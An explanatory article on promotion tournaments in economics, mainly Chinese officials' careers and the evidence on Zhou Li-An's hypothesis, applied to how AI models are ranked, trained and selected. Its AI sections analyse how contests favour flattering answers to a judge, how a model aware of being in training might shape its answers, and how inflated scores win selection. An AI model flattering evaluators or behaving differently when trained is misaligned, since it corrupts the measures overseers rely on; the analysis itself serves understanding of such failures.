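# Promotion tournaments as a model for selecting and training competing AI agents

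## What is a promotion tournament, and which AI systems are chosen that way?

In economics, a tournament is a contest that rewards contestants for their rank rather than their absolute performance. In a promotion tournament, the reward is a higher post. An evaluator (economists say "principal") chooses a measure, ranks the contestants on it and promotes the highest-ranked. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analyzed such contests among employees in 1981. The best-known application to government concerns China. Zhou Li-An (周黎安), an economist at Peking University, argued in *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究* (2007, roughly "The promotion tournament among Chinese local officials") that China's regions grew so fast partly because their leaders competed with one another for promotion.

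Developers and users also choose, train and deploy many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by comparing them with one another. Some of what economists have learned about ranked officials may therefore apply to ranked AI systems.

### Rank, output and fixed targets

Suppose a province has three mayors, whose cities grow by 9%, 7% and 6% in a year. Under a piece rate, the governor pays contestants in proportion to their own output, such as 10,000 yuan for each percentage point of growth. Under a fixed target, the governor rewards every contestant who reaches a set level, whatever the others do, such as 100,000 yuan for each mayor who reaches 7%. Under a tournament, the governor has one vacancy and gives it to the mayor of the fastest-growing city. The table shows how the three mayors fare in an ordinary year and in a bad one, when a slump in exports cuts every city's growth by three percentage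 points.

| | Mayor A | Mayor B | Mayor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary year: growth** | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Piece rate | 90,000 yuan | 70,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan |
| Fixed target | 100,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan | nothing |
| Tournament | promotion | nothing | nothing |
| **Bad year: growth** | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Piece rate | 60,000 yuan | 40,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
| Fixed target | nothing | nothing | nothing |
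| Tournament | promotion | nothing | nothing |

The export slump is a common shock, an event that raises or lowers every contestant's result together. It cuts the mayors' pay under the piece rate and eliminates their bonus under the fixed target, although nobody worked less. Their ranking stays the same. Zhou considers this one of the main advantages of tournaments, because comparing contestants lets an evaluator remove the effect of shared influences that the evaluator cannot observe. The evaluator also needs to know only the order in which the contestants finished.

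Ranking has the drawback, not shown in the table, that each mayor's reward depends on what the other mayors do, which is not true under the piece rate. If Mayor B works harder and lifts growth in an ordinary year from 7% to 8.5%, the piece rate pays B 15,000 yuan more, but the tournament pays B nothing because A is still ahead. If B reaches 10%, A loses the promotion without having done any worse.

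### How Chinese officials rise

China has five tiers of government: the centre, 31 provincial units, prefecture-level cities, counties and townships. According to *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a province has on average 10 or 11 prefecture-level cities, each with about eight or nine counties. In each place, the Communist Party secretary is in practice the highest official, above the governor or mayor.

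Officials in the tier above decide who gets promoted. Since 1984 each tier has managed the leading posts one level down, so the centre picks provincial leaders and a province's party leadership picks the party secretaries of its cities. Leaders of two neighbouring cities therefore compete for promotion only if both cities are in the same province, as Fang, Li and Wu (2023) point out in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*. In *Cohorts, Competition and Construction*, Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang (2022) study the careers of city party secretaries from 1996 to 2014 and find that a secretary's closest rivals are those who took office in the same province at the same time. These groups had four members on average. A secretary who started alongside four others was 10 percentage points more likely to be promoted than one who started alongside eight.

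The chance of promotion depends on the tier. Zhou reports that 25.9% of the provincial party secretaries and governors who held office between 1979 and 2002 were promoted. Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang put city party secretaries' chance of promotion at the end of a term at 49%. Promotion seems to be hardest just above the county level. In *Career Backgrounds of Municipal Party Secretaries in China*, Kostka and Yu (2015) studied the biographies of 898 city party secretaries and found that fewer than 1% had come straight from a county post. That figure somewhat overstates the barrier, since a county leader can first move to a lesser city post, and 26% of the secretaries had worked in a county in at least one of their last five positions. Even so, Kostka and Yu doubt that promotion can motivate county officials as strongly as economists tend to assume, because so few of them can expect to reach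 a city's top post.

An official who misses promotion at one level cannot compete at the next, and each rank has an age limit. Zhou estimates that, with five-year terms, an official needs at least twenty years to reach provincial rank, so missing one round may permanently end an official's chances of rising further. For a long time, leaving was hardly an option either, because a dismissed official would struggle to find other work. That changed gradually as the market economy grew.

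Growth targets pass down the same hierarchy. The central government announces a national target each March, provinces then set their own, usually higher, and cities often go higher still, according to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy* from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The national five-year plan that began in 2006 aimed for annual growth of 7.5% in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. The 31 provincial plans averaged 10.1%, ranging from 8.5% to 13%, and the national planning commission sent provinces an urgent notice to slow down. Li and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2015, cities set annual targets another two to three percentage points above those of their provinces.

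These targets have not been binding since China gave up central planning, so it is odd that they escalate. Zhou attributes the escalation to the contest. A governor whose province must outgrow other provinces needs fast-growing cities and so makes the mayors compete, and the mayors do the same with their counties. Li and colleagues add a reason why targets can keep rising at each lower tier. Subordinates may give up if a superior sets the target too high, but officials at lower tiers have fewer rivals in their group, so they have better odds of winning and will tolerate a higher target.

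The Chinese system was never a pure tournament, because superiors assess officials partly on whether they meet a growth target, which looks like a fixed target. In December 2013 the Party's personnel department told local authorities to stop ranking places by GDP and using GDP growth as the main test of an official, and the escalation of targets then weakened, as Zhou (2022) reports in *Promotion Tournaments*. This account best fits the years from the early 1980s to 2013.

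### Zhou's hypothesis

Zhou argued that officials of equal rank competed for promotion by delivering economic growth, and that this competition was a more basic and lasting source of their effort than money. Yingyi Qian, Barry Weingast and others had developed the most influential theory of the time, "federalism, Chinese style", in which local governments pursued growth because they could keep part of the extra tax revenue. Zhou objected that the central government often revised its revenue-sharing contracts with the provinces after the fact, and in 1994 replaced them with a tax system that moved a large share of revenue to Beijing, yet local officials pursued growth as eagerly as before. In his 2022 review he adds that tax revenue does not belong to the official who raises it, so a theory based on revenue still needs a reason for an individual mayor to care, whereas a mayor has a personal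 stake in a career.

Promotion also has an advantage over cash as a prize. The evaluator has to fill the vacancy anyway, so promoting the winner costs nothing extra, and the evaluator has little reason to break the promise afterwards.

Zhou did not think that a promotion tournament would work just anywhere. He named five conditions:

- one authority controls careers and can set the standard for promotion;
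- there is an objective measure that both sides can see;
- the evaluator can separate and compare the contestants' results;
- contestants have a good deal of control over the measure;
- contestants cannot easily collude.

He contrasts China with the United States, where voters may judge a governor by comparing their taxes with those in neighbouring states. He does not count this competition by comparison as a full promotion tournament, because voters want different things, no single authority decides a governor's future, and the state legislature has much of the control over taxes.

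The hypothesis doesn't depend on GDP. Zhou sees the same kind of contest in the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s, when provinces tried to outdo one another with absurd claims about their grain harvests. In 2022 he complained that scholars kept reducing his theory to a correlation between GDP growth and promotion, when an evaluator could just as well rank officials by the number of days with clean air.

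Still, the version about growth depends on that correlation, or at least on officials having believed in it. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted when their economies did well. Other researchers dispute the pattern. In *An economic analysis of the political promotion system in China*, Pi (2017) summarizes their main objections, which are that officials with poor results also rise and that factional ties may matter a great deal. Zhou concedes that the studies do not all agree.

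### Incentive and selection

A tournament can change behaviour through incentives or selection. An incentive effect occurs when contestants change their behaviour because they foresee the reward, as when a mayor builds a ring road in the hope of promotion. A selection effect occurs when keeping or copying winners changes which behaviours survive, whether or not any contestant intends it. If mayors who build roads win more promotions, provincial governments could fill up with people who like building roads, even if they all built them simply because they enjoyed it.

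Both can operate at once among Chinese officials, which makes them hard to tell apart. Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang isolated the incentive effect by looking at the number of rivals who start alongside a city secretary. That number is fixed before the term begins and is unrelated to the secretary's observable traits. Secretaries with fewer rivals had faster economic growth in their cities, and their better odds of promotion are the likely reason.

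As a remedy, hiding the ranking from the contestants would weaken the incentive effect but leave the selection effect unchanged.

### Three AI settings

Finished AI models compete for users and revenue. Businesses and members of the public can consult leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by test scores or by people's votes between pairs of answers. Developers have normally finished training a model before anyone ranks it, so the ranking affects which models people use (a selection effect) but not how the ranked model behaves. The incentive effect is on developers, who expect the ranking and can consider it when deciding what to train and which version to enter.

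Training often involves a contest too, among several answers that one model gives to the same request. A person, another model or an automatic check compares the answers, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the winner more likely. If a checker rewards every answer that passes a test, training has a fixed target instead of a contest, unless the algorithm also scores each answer against the others.

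Such a contest works mainly by selection, which can be strong. In a simple example, one answer in ten flatters the judge, and a flattering answer always beats a plain one. Answers are paired at random, and copies of the winners fill the next round. A plain answer can win only against another plain one, so the share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The next four rounds raise it to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97%. This increase requires no foresight. Real training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) instead of copying answers, so the pace will differ, but the direction is the same. There could also be an incentive effect if a model recognised that it was in training and chose its answers accordingly.

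In the remaining setting, the contestants are deployed agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An operator may give several agents the same job and use only the best result, send more work to the agents with the best record, or shut down the worst. The agents may know about the contest because the operator's instructions mention it or because they can see the scores. Operators who keep the winners create a selection effect, and an agent that has read about the prize may also act differently in the same session, without further training. Researchers can test for this change without settling whether the agent wants anything, by running the same agent on the same task with and without the information about the contest and comparing what it does.

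Agents that know they are competing look most like Chinese officials, but this comparison still needs testing, and Zhou's conditions suggest where it might fail. The people who consult a leaderboard are more like American voters than a provincial party committee, because there are many of them, they want different things, and none of them controls a model's future. Attempts in training all come from the same model, so they are not rivals with separate careers. An official who loses has spent perhaps twenty years seeking promotion and may never get another chance, while it is unclear whether an agent has anything comparable at stake.

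## What does tournament theory predict about effort, cheating and who wins?

The standard economic model of a tournament comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). It links a contestant's effort to the size of the prize and how much luck affects the result, and small extensions cover sabotage and falsification. The model covers only the incentive effect, so the selection effect must be calculated separately.

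### Effort

Two contestants compete for two prizes, one larger than the other. Each contestant's output is the effort they choose plus noise, which is luck and anything else outside their control. The contestant with the higher output gets the larger prize, regardless of the margin. The difference between the two prizes is the prize spread.

Effort changes the result only when the contest is close. If both contestants work equally hard, the one with the better luck wins, and a little extra effort matters only if their luck would otherwise have been almost equal. Let g(0) stand for how common such near ties are. More exactly, it is the probability density of the difference between the two noises at zero, so a small increase in effort raises the chance of winning by g(0) times that increase. Each contestant works harder until the gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

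prize spread × g(0) = marginal cost of effort

Suppose that effort e costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e. The prize spread is 10, and each contestant's noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 2. Then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.141, and each contestant chooses an effort of 10 × 0.141, or about 1.41. An extra 0.1 of effort would raise the chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points, which is worth 0.141, but would cost 0.146.

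Doubling the noise halves g(0), and effort falls to 0.71. The evaluator could restore effort by doubling the prize spread. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2025) show that incentives in tournaments with many ranks also come from near ties, at the ranks where the prize changes.

Effort depends only on the spread between the prizes, while their level affects whether people enter the contest. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. The president's salary is a prize that motivates the vice-presidents, whether or not it matches what the president produces.

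Too little noise is also a problem. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives an effort of 5.64, which would cost each contestant 15.9 to compete for a spread of 10. Either would do better to give up. But if one gives up, the other can win with very little effort, which gives the first a reason to compete again. No pair of efforts is stable, and Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

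Adding rivals usually weakens the incentive, because each contestant is less often nearly tied for first place. With one prize, the same spread of 10 and the same noise, effort falls from 1.16 in a group of five to 0.83 in a group of nine. This fits Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang's finding that Chinese cities grew faster when their party secretaries had fewer rivals.

Unequal contestants also have fewer near ties, so extra effort is less likely to change the result. If one of two contestants starts with an advantage of 4 units of output, both cut their effort from 1.41 to 0.52, and the favourite wins 92% of the time. Lazear and Rosen study a slightly different case, in which effort is harder for some workers than for others. When a firm cannot tell the two types apart and mixes them at random, one type generally works too hard and the other not hard enough. Workers also don't sort themselves into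 suitable contests, because everyone prefers to join the strongest league, where the prizes are better.

### Common shocks

A common shock, such as the mayors' bad year, leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not affect effort in a tournament. But each contestant's reward also depends on the rival's luck. Lazear and Rosen write σ² for the variance of each contestant's individual luck. The noise in a two-person contest then has variance 2σ², while the noise under a fixed target has variance σ² plus the variance of the common shock. The tournament is less noisy only if the common shock's variance is larger than σ².

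The table continues the example. The fixed target pays a bonus of 10 and is set at the level a contestant reaches half the time. The piece rate pays 1.41 per unit of output and always produces an effort of 1.41, because luck does not change what another unit of effort earns.

| SD of common shock | Effort: fixed target | Effort: tournament | SD of pay: piece rate | SD of pay: tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
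| 0 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Without a common shock, the fixed target draws more effort than the tournament from the same bonus, and the piece rate draws the same effort as the tournament with much less risk. When the common shock is large, the tournament draws more effort than the fixed target and carries less risk than the piece rate.

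Whether this matters depends on how contestants feel about risk. If they care only about their average earnings, Lazear and Rosen show that a piece rate, a fixed target and a tournament can all produce the efficient level of effort, because the evaluator can always offset noise with a larger prize. Contestants who dislike risk must be paid to bear it, so the least noisy scheme is cheaper. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved three general results for such contestants:

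- without a common shock, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament;
- with a sufficiently large common shock, the best tournament beats the best individual contracts;
- with enough contestants, a tournament does as well as if the evaluator could observe the common shock directly.

These results are an instance of the informativeness principle (Holmström, 2016, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*), which is that pay should depend on everything that is informative about what the contestant did, and on nothing else. A rival's output is informative if the same shock hit both contestants. Otherwise, basing pay on it only adds the rival's luck to the contestant's own.

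Ranking is a crude way to remove a common shock because it ignores the size of the gaps between contestants. An evaluator who can measure output accurately could compare each contestant with the group's average. Ranking is most attractive when it is much easier to see who did better than to measure how well each one did, which Lazear and Rosen think is true of executives but not of salespeople. The argument for ranking also requires the shock to affect everyone equally. A slump in exports that hits a port harder than an inland city can change their ranking.

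The best way to divide prizes also depends on the kind of luck involved. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies how to get the most effort from a fixed prize budget when the evaluator can also require a minimum performance. For normal noise and other distributions in which extreme luck is rare, the evaluator should give the whole budget to the best performer who qualifies. For some heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few contestants have enormous luck, the evaluator should share the budget equally among everyone who qualifies, which replaces the competition with a fixed target.

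### Sabotage and falsification

A contestant can also win by making the rival do worse. In the example, let each contestant reduce the other's output by an amount s, at a cost of s². Sabotage improves a contestant's chance of winning exactly as much as the same amount of effort does, so each contestant increases it until

prize spread × g(0) = marginal cost of sabotage

The left-hand side is the same as in the condition for effort. With a spread of 10, each contestant chooses an effort of 1.41 and sabotage of 0.71. A spread of 20 doubles both, to 2.82 and 1.41. Because both contestants sabotage equally, each still wins half the time, but the evaluator loses the output they destroy.

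A wider spread can even reduce total output. In the example, output still rises with the spread because sabotage costs more than effort. If sabotage cost only s²/4, each contestant would choose 2.82 units of it at a spread of 10, twice as much as effort, and a wider spread would increase the damage. If even the smallest act of sabotage carried an extra cost, such as a risk of dismissal, contestants would not sabotage each other until the spread was large enough to justify it. With an extra cost of 1 per unit, sabotage would begin at a spread of about 7.1.

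Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, review the economic research and give a general version of this condition for any number of contestants. They note one exception in which sabotage does not depend on the spread, but it requires very restrictive assumptions about costs and production. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Lazear concluded that a firm that rewards workers by comparing them should narrow pay differences somewhat to reduce uncooperative behaviour, although this also lowers effort. A piece rate or fixed target avoids this trade-off because nobody gains from a rival's failure.

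In most models with three or more contestants, a saboteur targets the most capable rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler compare this to a shooting contest among three people, in which the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at that person first. Capable contestants who expect sabotage may stay out of the contest, or hold back in the early rounds to avoid becoming a target. A tournament with sabotage may therefore fail to promote the best contestant even if the evaluator measures output perfectly. Experiments have confirmed parts of this account.

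Falsification fits into the model in the same way. A contestant who can inflate the reported measure at some cost will do so until the marginal cost equals the spread times g(0), so a wider spread increases falsification along with effort. Unlike sabotage, falsification also raises a contestant's reward under a piece rate or a fixed target. If every contestant exaggerates equally, only the reported totals are wrong, but the ranking becomes less accurate when some exaggerate more than others.

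In a tournament, a contestant's gain from cheating also depends on whether rivals cheat, according to *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, which considers cheating such as doping, plagiarism and creative accounting. The same rules can therefore have several equilibria, so contestants may settle into widespread cheating or very little. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* finds that the leader has more incentive to cheat than the trailing contestant when audits are unlikely, and less when audits are likely. A plausible reason for the reversal is that a contestant who is already behind has little to lose if caught.

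### Several tasks and one measure

Most jobs include work that nobody can measure well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows the conditions under which this neglect occurs.

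In the simplest version, a teacher finds an hour of any task equally tiring and likes the work enough to do a certain number of hours, say 40 a week, without a bonus. On a fixed salary, the teacher does not mind how those hours are divided and will follow the school's wishes. Any bonus for test scores, however small, makes an hour of test preparation more rewarding than an hour of anything else, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on it. With a larger bonus, the teacher works more hours, all on test preparation.

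If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured one is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose completion date can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail cannot. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk and the measure of timeliness is accurate. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial work is more standardized and its quality is easier to check.

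The result is less extreme when the tasks compete only partly for the same time. Suppose that each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, and that the teacher does not mind risk. The best bonus per measured hour is then

value of a measured hour − ½ × value of an unmeasured hour

If measured and unmeasured hours are each worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5 instead of the full 1. If an unmeasured hour is worth 2, the best bonus is zero. The formula also allows for tasks that support each other. If better basic skills make it easier to teach creative thinking, the school should pay more for test scores than it would if it cared only about those scores.

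Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze one worker whose pay rises linearly with measured output. Their logic also applies to tournaments because the prize spread times g(0) acts like a piece rate. In the earlier example, a unit of measured output was worth 1.41 to a contestant and a unit of unmeasured output was worth nothing. Effort diversion therefore grows with the prize spread, as sabotage and falsification do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of a fixed salary is harder to apply to promotion, because a school can abolish a bonus but a government still has to choose someone, on some basis, to fill a vacant post.

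In this model, strong incentives still work well if the evaluator can measure everything important, or if the neglected tasks do not matter much. The damage also depends on how easily contestants can move effort between tasks, which is an empirical question for both officials and AI developers.

### Who wins

In Lazear and Rosen's model, identical contestants all work equally hard, and luck decides who wins. When abilities differ, an evaluator may use the tournament to find the most able contestant as well as to encourage effort. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Political Meritocracy*, show that these aims conflict. In their model of Chinese mayors, a tournament produces larger differences in effort between more and less able mayors than a piece rate does. The most able mayor is then more likely to stand out, but total output is lower, and misreporting by mayors makes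 the tournament less effective at identifying ability.

Selection can also go wrong when contestants do not react to the prize. Suppose an evaluator ranks 10 candidates by score and picks the highest. Each score is the candidate's ability plus inflation, which is anything that changes the score without changing ability. For an official, inflation might be a lucky harvest or a habit of optimistic reporting. For an AI model, it might be familiarity with the test questions or a style that judges like. Ability and inflation both average 0, and ability has a standard deviation of 1.

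The highest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ability has standard deviation 1 and inflation is independent of ability with standard deviation s, scores have standard deviation √(1 + s²), so the winner's score is on average 1.54 × √(1 + s²) above the mean. Ability accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores and, on average, for the same share of the winner's lead over the mean.

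| SD of inflation | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability | Winner's expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

As inflation varies more across candidates, the winner has a higher score but is actually worse, because the evaluator picks the highest score, which tends to belong to a candidate with a lot of inflation.

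*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for this overestimate and applies it to selecting AI models and to "best-of-n" sampling, in which a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It also shows that when ten bidders estimate the value of the same item and the highest estimate wins, a bidder whose estimate is exactly right wins only about once in 500 contests, because all nine others must guess too low. By the same arithmetic, an AI model with an accurate score would rarely top a leaderboard of ten equally able models.

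Animal breeders have long known the same relationship. When they select parents for a visible trait such as milk yield, only the inherited part of the parents' advantage reaches the next generation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the breeders' equation to systems that repeatedly test several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The true gain is the measured advantage multiplied by the share of the variation that is real. That share is a fifth in the table's last row.

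Replacing the ranking with a fixed target may not solve the problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* also considers a single harmful change, tested with random error whose standard deviation equals the size of the harm. A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured effect will accept this one about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the true effect by an average of about 1.5 times the size of the harm.

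These calculations do not include the prize spread. Narrowing it should reduce sabotage, falsification and diverted effort among contestants who foresee the prize, but it will not change which of 10 finished candidates has the highest score. A more accurate measure would improve selection. The evaluator can retest the candidates and average their scores if the inflated scores are just luck, but if they come from a lasting trait, such as a habit of flattery, repeating the same test will inflate the scores again.

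The figures in the table assume that ability and inflation are independent and normally distributed, that all candidates come from the same population, and that the evaluator sees only the score. Under these assumptions, selecting by score is still better than choosing at random, because even an expected ability of 0.69 is well above the average of 0. With an inflation SD of 2, increasing the number of candidates to 100 raises the winner's expected ability from 0.69 to 1.12, but it raises the winner's expected inflation more, from 2.75 to 4.49.

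Independence is the assumption that matters most. The next table keeps the inflation SD at 2 and changes the correlation between inflation and ability.

| Correlation of ability and inflation | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.07 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 2.67 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.06 | −0.69 |

If abler candidates inflate their scores more, the contest still selects them fairly well, though it exaggerates how good they are. If weaker candidates inflate more, perhaps because they have more need to, the contest can stop favoring ability. When the correlation between ability and inflation is −0.5, the winner is on average no better than a candidate drawn at random. At −0.8, the winner is on average worse than a random candidate, and adding more candidates makes the choice worse still.

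The relationship between score and true quality may also be different for extreme candidates than for ordinary ones, so that selection helps at first and then does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which a measure overrates some rare, bad outputs. A single random output has an average true quality of 0.31. As the system generates more outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, true quality first rises to about 0.68. With thousands of outputs, it falls towards 0.10, because the rare bad ones almost always turn up and win. When the measure instead overrates a common bad output, selection lowers quality from the start.

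## Were Chinese officials really promoted by rank?

Most tests of Zhou's hypothesis compare officials' growth records with their later careers. If officials with faster-growing economies won promotion more often, that would fit a tournament, but it would also fit other explanations:

- Superiors may promote anyone who reaches a certain level of growth, which is a fixed target.
- Superiors may use growth figures to learn who is able, while officials behave as they would have anyway.
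- A powerful patron may steer money to a favoured official's province and also arrange the promotion.

*Career Paths in Hierarchies* (Li, Liu and Yao, 2023) gives a formal example of the second explanation. In its simplest model, officials' output depends only on ability and luck, and a superior promotes them once their record suggests enough ability. Officials have no rivals and cannot choose to work harder, yet more able officials still rise faster. Growth and promotion would therefore be correlated in the data even though nobody was competing.

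To establish that promotion worked as a tournament, researchers would also have to show that superiors compared officials with one another, that officials believed this, and that the belief changed what they did. Few studies test any of these points.

### Provincial leaders

The main evidence in favour is still Li and Zhou's 2005 study of provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Li and Zhou found that leaders with strong growth were more likely to be promoted and those with weak growth were more likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office predicted these outcomes better than growth in a single year. A sensible evaluator would use the average, because averaging removes some of the luck. If luck is independent from year to year, a four-year average contains half as much of it as a single year's figure.

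Some provinces grow faster than others whoever governs them. Chen, Li and Zhou (2005), in *Relative performance evaluation and the turnover of provincial leaders in China*, therefore compared leaders' performance with that of their predecessors, and found that this too helped to explain their careers. The comparison removes a province's lasting advantages, but it doesn't rank rivals against each other. A predecessor's record works more like a fixed target that differs from province to province, so two governors can both beat their targets, and a national boom will help both of them do it.

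Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the link. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, report that a 2010 reanalysis, led by Tao, could not reproduce Li and Zhou's result after correcting errors in the data. They also examined all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. Faster growth did not improve a provincial leader's chance of promotion under any of the four top leaders of the period. Having worked with the current top leader earlier in their careers raised their chance of promotion in a given year by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 10%. Sharing a home province or a university with the top leader made no difference.

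Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu had reached a similar conclusion in 2012. They studied how officials ranked within the Party's Central Committee, its body of senior leaders, between 1982 and 2002. As Su and Tao summarize the results, ties to the Party's general secretary improved an official's rank, but GDP growth did not. Rank within the committee can show a rise in standing that might not appear as a change of job title.

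Connections are hard to study because well-connected officials may also be more able or more ambitious. Su and Tao therefore compare the same official under different top leaders. An official who had worked with Jiang Zemin, for example, lost a tie to the top leader when Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang in 2002, but kept the same talents. This method is a good test of connections but is less suitable for testing growth, because comparing officials only with themselves removes differences in lasting ability, which may be what superiors are looking for. Su and Tao accept that it tests a different version of the hypothesis, but they also found no benefit from growth in a simpler comparison between officials.

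Growth and connections may also reinforce each other's effect on promotion, as Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) conclude in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*. They studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009 and found that growth was associated with promotion, more strongly for leaders who had once worked with a top politician.

A connection might help a candidate because superiors know more about people they have worked with, or because they favour them. Bramoullé and Huremović (2026), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalysed Jia and colleagues' data to separate the two explanations. Extra information would help some connected candidates and hurt others, so their promotions would look less predictable to an outsider. Favouritism would make promotion easier for all of them. Bramoullé and Huremović found strong evidence of favouritism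 and no sign of extra information.

A lower bar for connected leaders can also make growth look more important to their promotion than it is. Suppose strong growth raises an unconnected leader's chance of promotion from 5% to 12%. In the kind of statistical model that Bramoullé and Huremović use, the same growth would raise a connected leader's chance from 12% to 26% if the lower bar had put that leader at 12% to begin with. Growth then adds twice as many percentage points to the connected leader's chance, although superiors give it the same weight for both leaders.

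### City leaders

Cities offer researchers many more leaders to study, and high-level politics probably matters less in those leaders' promotions. But a city's growth depends on much besides its leaders. In *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth*, Yao and Zhang (2015) separate leaders' effects on growth from other influences by following leaders who moved between cities.

Suppose city A grows by 12% a year under leader X, who then moves to city B, where growth is 9%. If X contributes equally in both places, A has an advantage of three percentage points. Now suppose A grows by 10% under leader Y and B by 8% under leader Z. Y did two points worse than X in the same city, while Z did only one point worse, so Z contributed more than Y even though Z's city grew more slowly. Yao and Zhang make this comparison statistically, adjusting for the year, population, inflation and how rich the city was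 at the start.

The method can compare only cities linked by leaders who moved between them. Of the 2,138 party secretaries and mayors in the data, 321 served in more than one city. The largest linked group contained 175 cities and 1,196 leaders. In that group, leaders' contributions differed by more than chance would explain, and leaders who did better than expected in one city tended to do so in the next. A stricter test that compared only successive leaders of the same city found no difference between them.

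Yao and Zhang then asked whether leaders who contributed more were promoted more often between 1998 and 2010. On average they were not, and contribution mattered only for older leaders. With the dividing line at age 49, the older leader who contributed most was 22 percentage points more likely to be promoted in a given year than the one who contributed least. The gap was 18 points with the line at 50, 29 points at 51, and 15 points at 52, where it was no longer statistically significant. Yao and Zhang suggest that superiors know more about older officials, or that they have already chosen some younger ones for promotion. Both explanations are plausible, but an effect that appears in only one age group and varies this much with the dividing line is weaker evidence than an effect on leaders in general.

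Li, Liu and Yao used a similar estimate of ability for a larger set of officials from 1994 to 2017, and found that more able officials were promoted faster at both city and provincial level. But officials who had risen quickly before waited longer for their next promotion. Their explanation is that superiors worry that someone promoted quickly was merely lucky, and want to see more results first. If so, superiors are guarding against the problem described earlier, that contest winners tend to look more able than they are.

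Studies that measure a city's growth without isolating the leader's contribution reach different conclusions about whether growth helps leaders get promoted. Landry (2003), in *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, found that economic performance had little effect on mayors' promotion between 1990 and 2000. *Incentive or Selection?* covers leaders of 335 cities from 1999 to 2009 and reports that faster relative growth significantly raised their chances of promotion. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, collected his own data on city leaders and found no correlation between growth and promotion. He also reanalysed three earlier papers on cities, including Yao and Zhang's. According to Su and Tao, some of the published findings he examined disappeared once he corrected the statistical models.

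Studies may disagree partly because they define promotion differently. Yao and Zhang count a mayor's move to party secretary as a promotion, even in the same city, and by their definition 56% of terms ended in promotion. A study that counted only moves into the provincial leadership would find fewer promotions and might find different reasons for them. Zeng and Wong (2021), in *Time Is Power*, object more generally to judging a career by a single step. Because each rank has an age limit, an official promoted at 45 has far more room to rise than one promoted at 55, but a yes-or-no measure treats the two promotions as equal.

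Results other than growth might also have counted. Suárez Serrato and colleagues found that mayors' reported success in enforcing birth control predicted their promotion.

### Did competition change what leaders did?

Even a reliable link between growth and promotion would not show that officials worked harder because of it, so Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023) tested the effect on behaviour directly in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* They studied city party secretaries competing for seats on the provincial party's standing committee, its inner leadership.

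Pang and colleagues measured effort by the share of a city's budget spent on infrastructure from 2000 to 2006, and by the city's borrowing through financing companies, relative to its GDP, from 2006 to 2015. Infrastructure raises GDP quickly, and borrowing for it takes extra work and some political risk. They first checked whether effort changed with the number of vacancies per candidate. They found no significant effect, with or without the secretaries who were over 57 or had served less than two years, who had little chance of promotion.

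Their other analysis roughly tests tournament theory's prediction that effort is greatest when the result is close. If seven posts are open, secretaries ranked sixth to eighth on growth have the most to gain from a little more effort. Those near the top are fairly safe, and those near the bottom may give up. Pang and colleagues found no significant difference in effort among these groups, whether they used growth itself or growth relative to the predecessor's.

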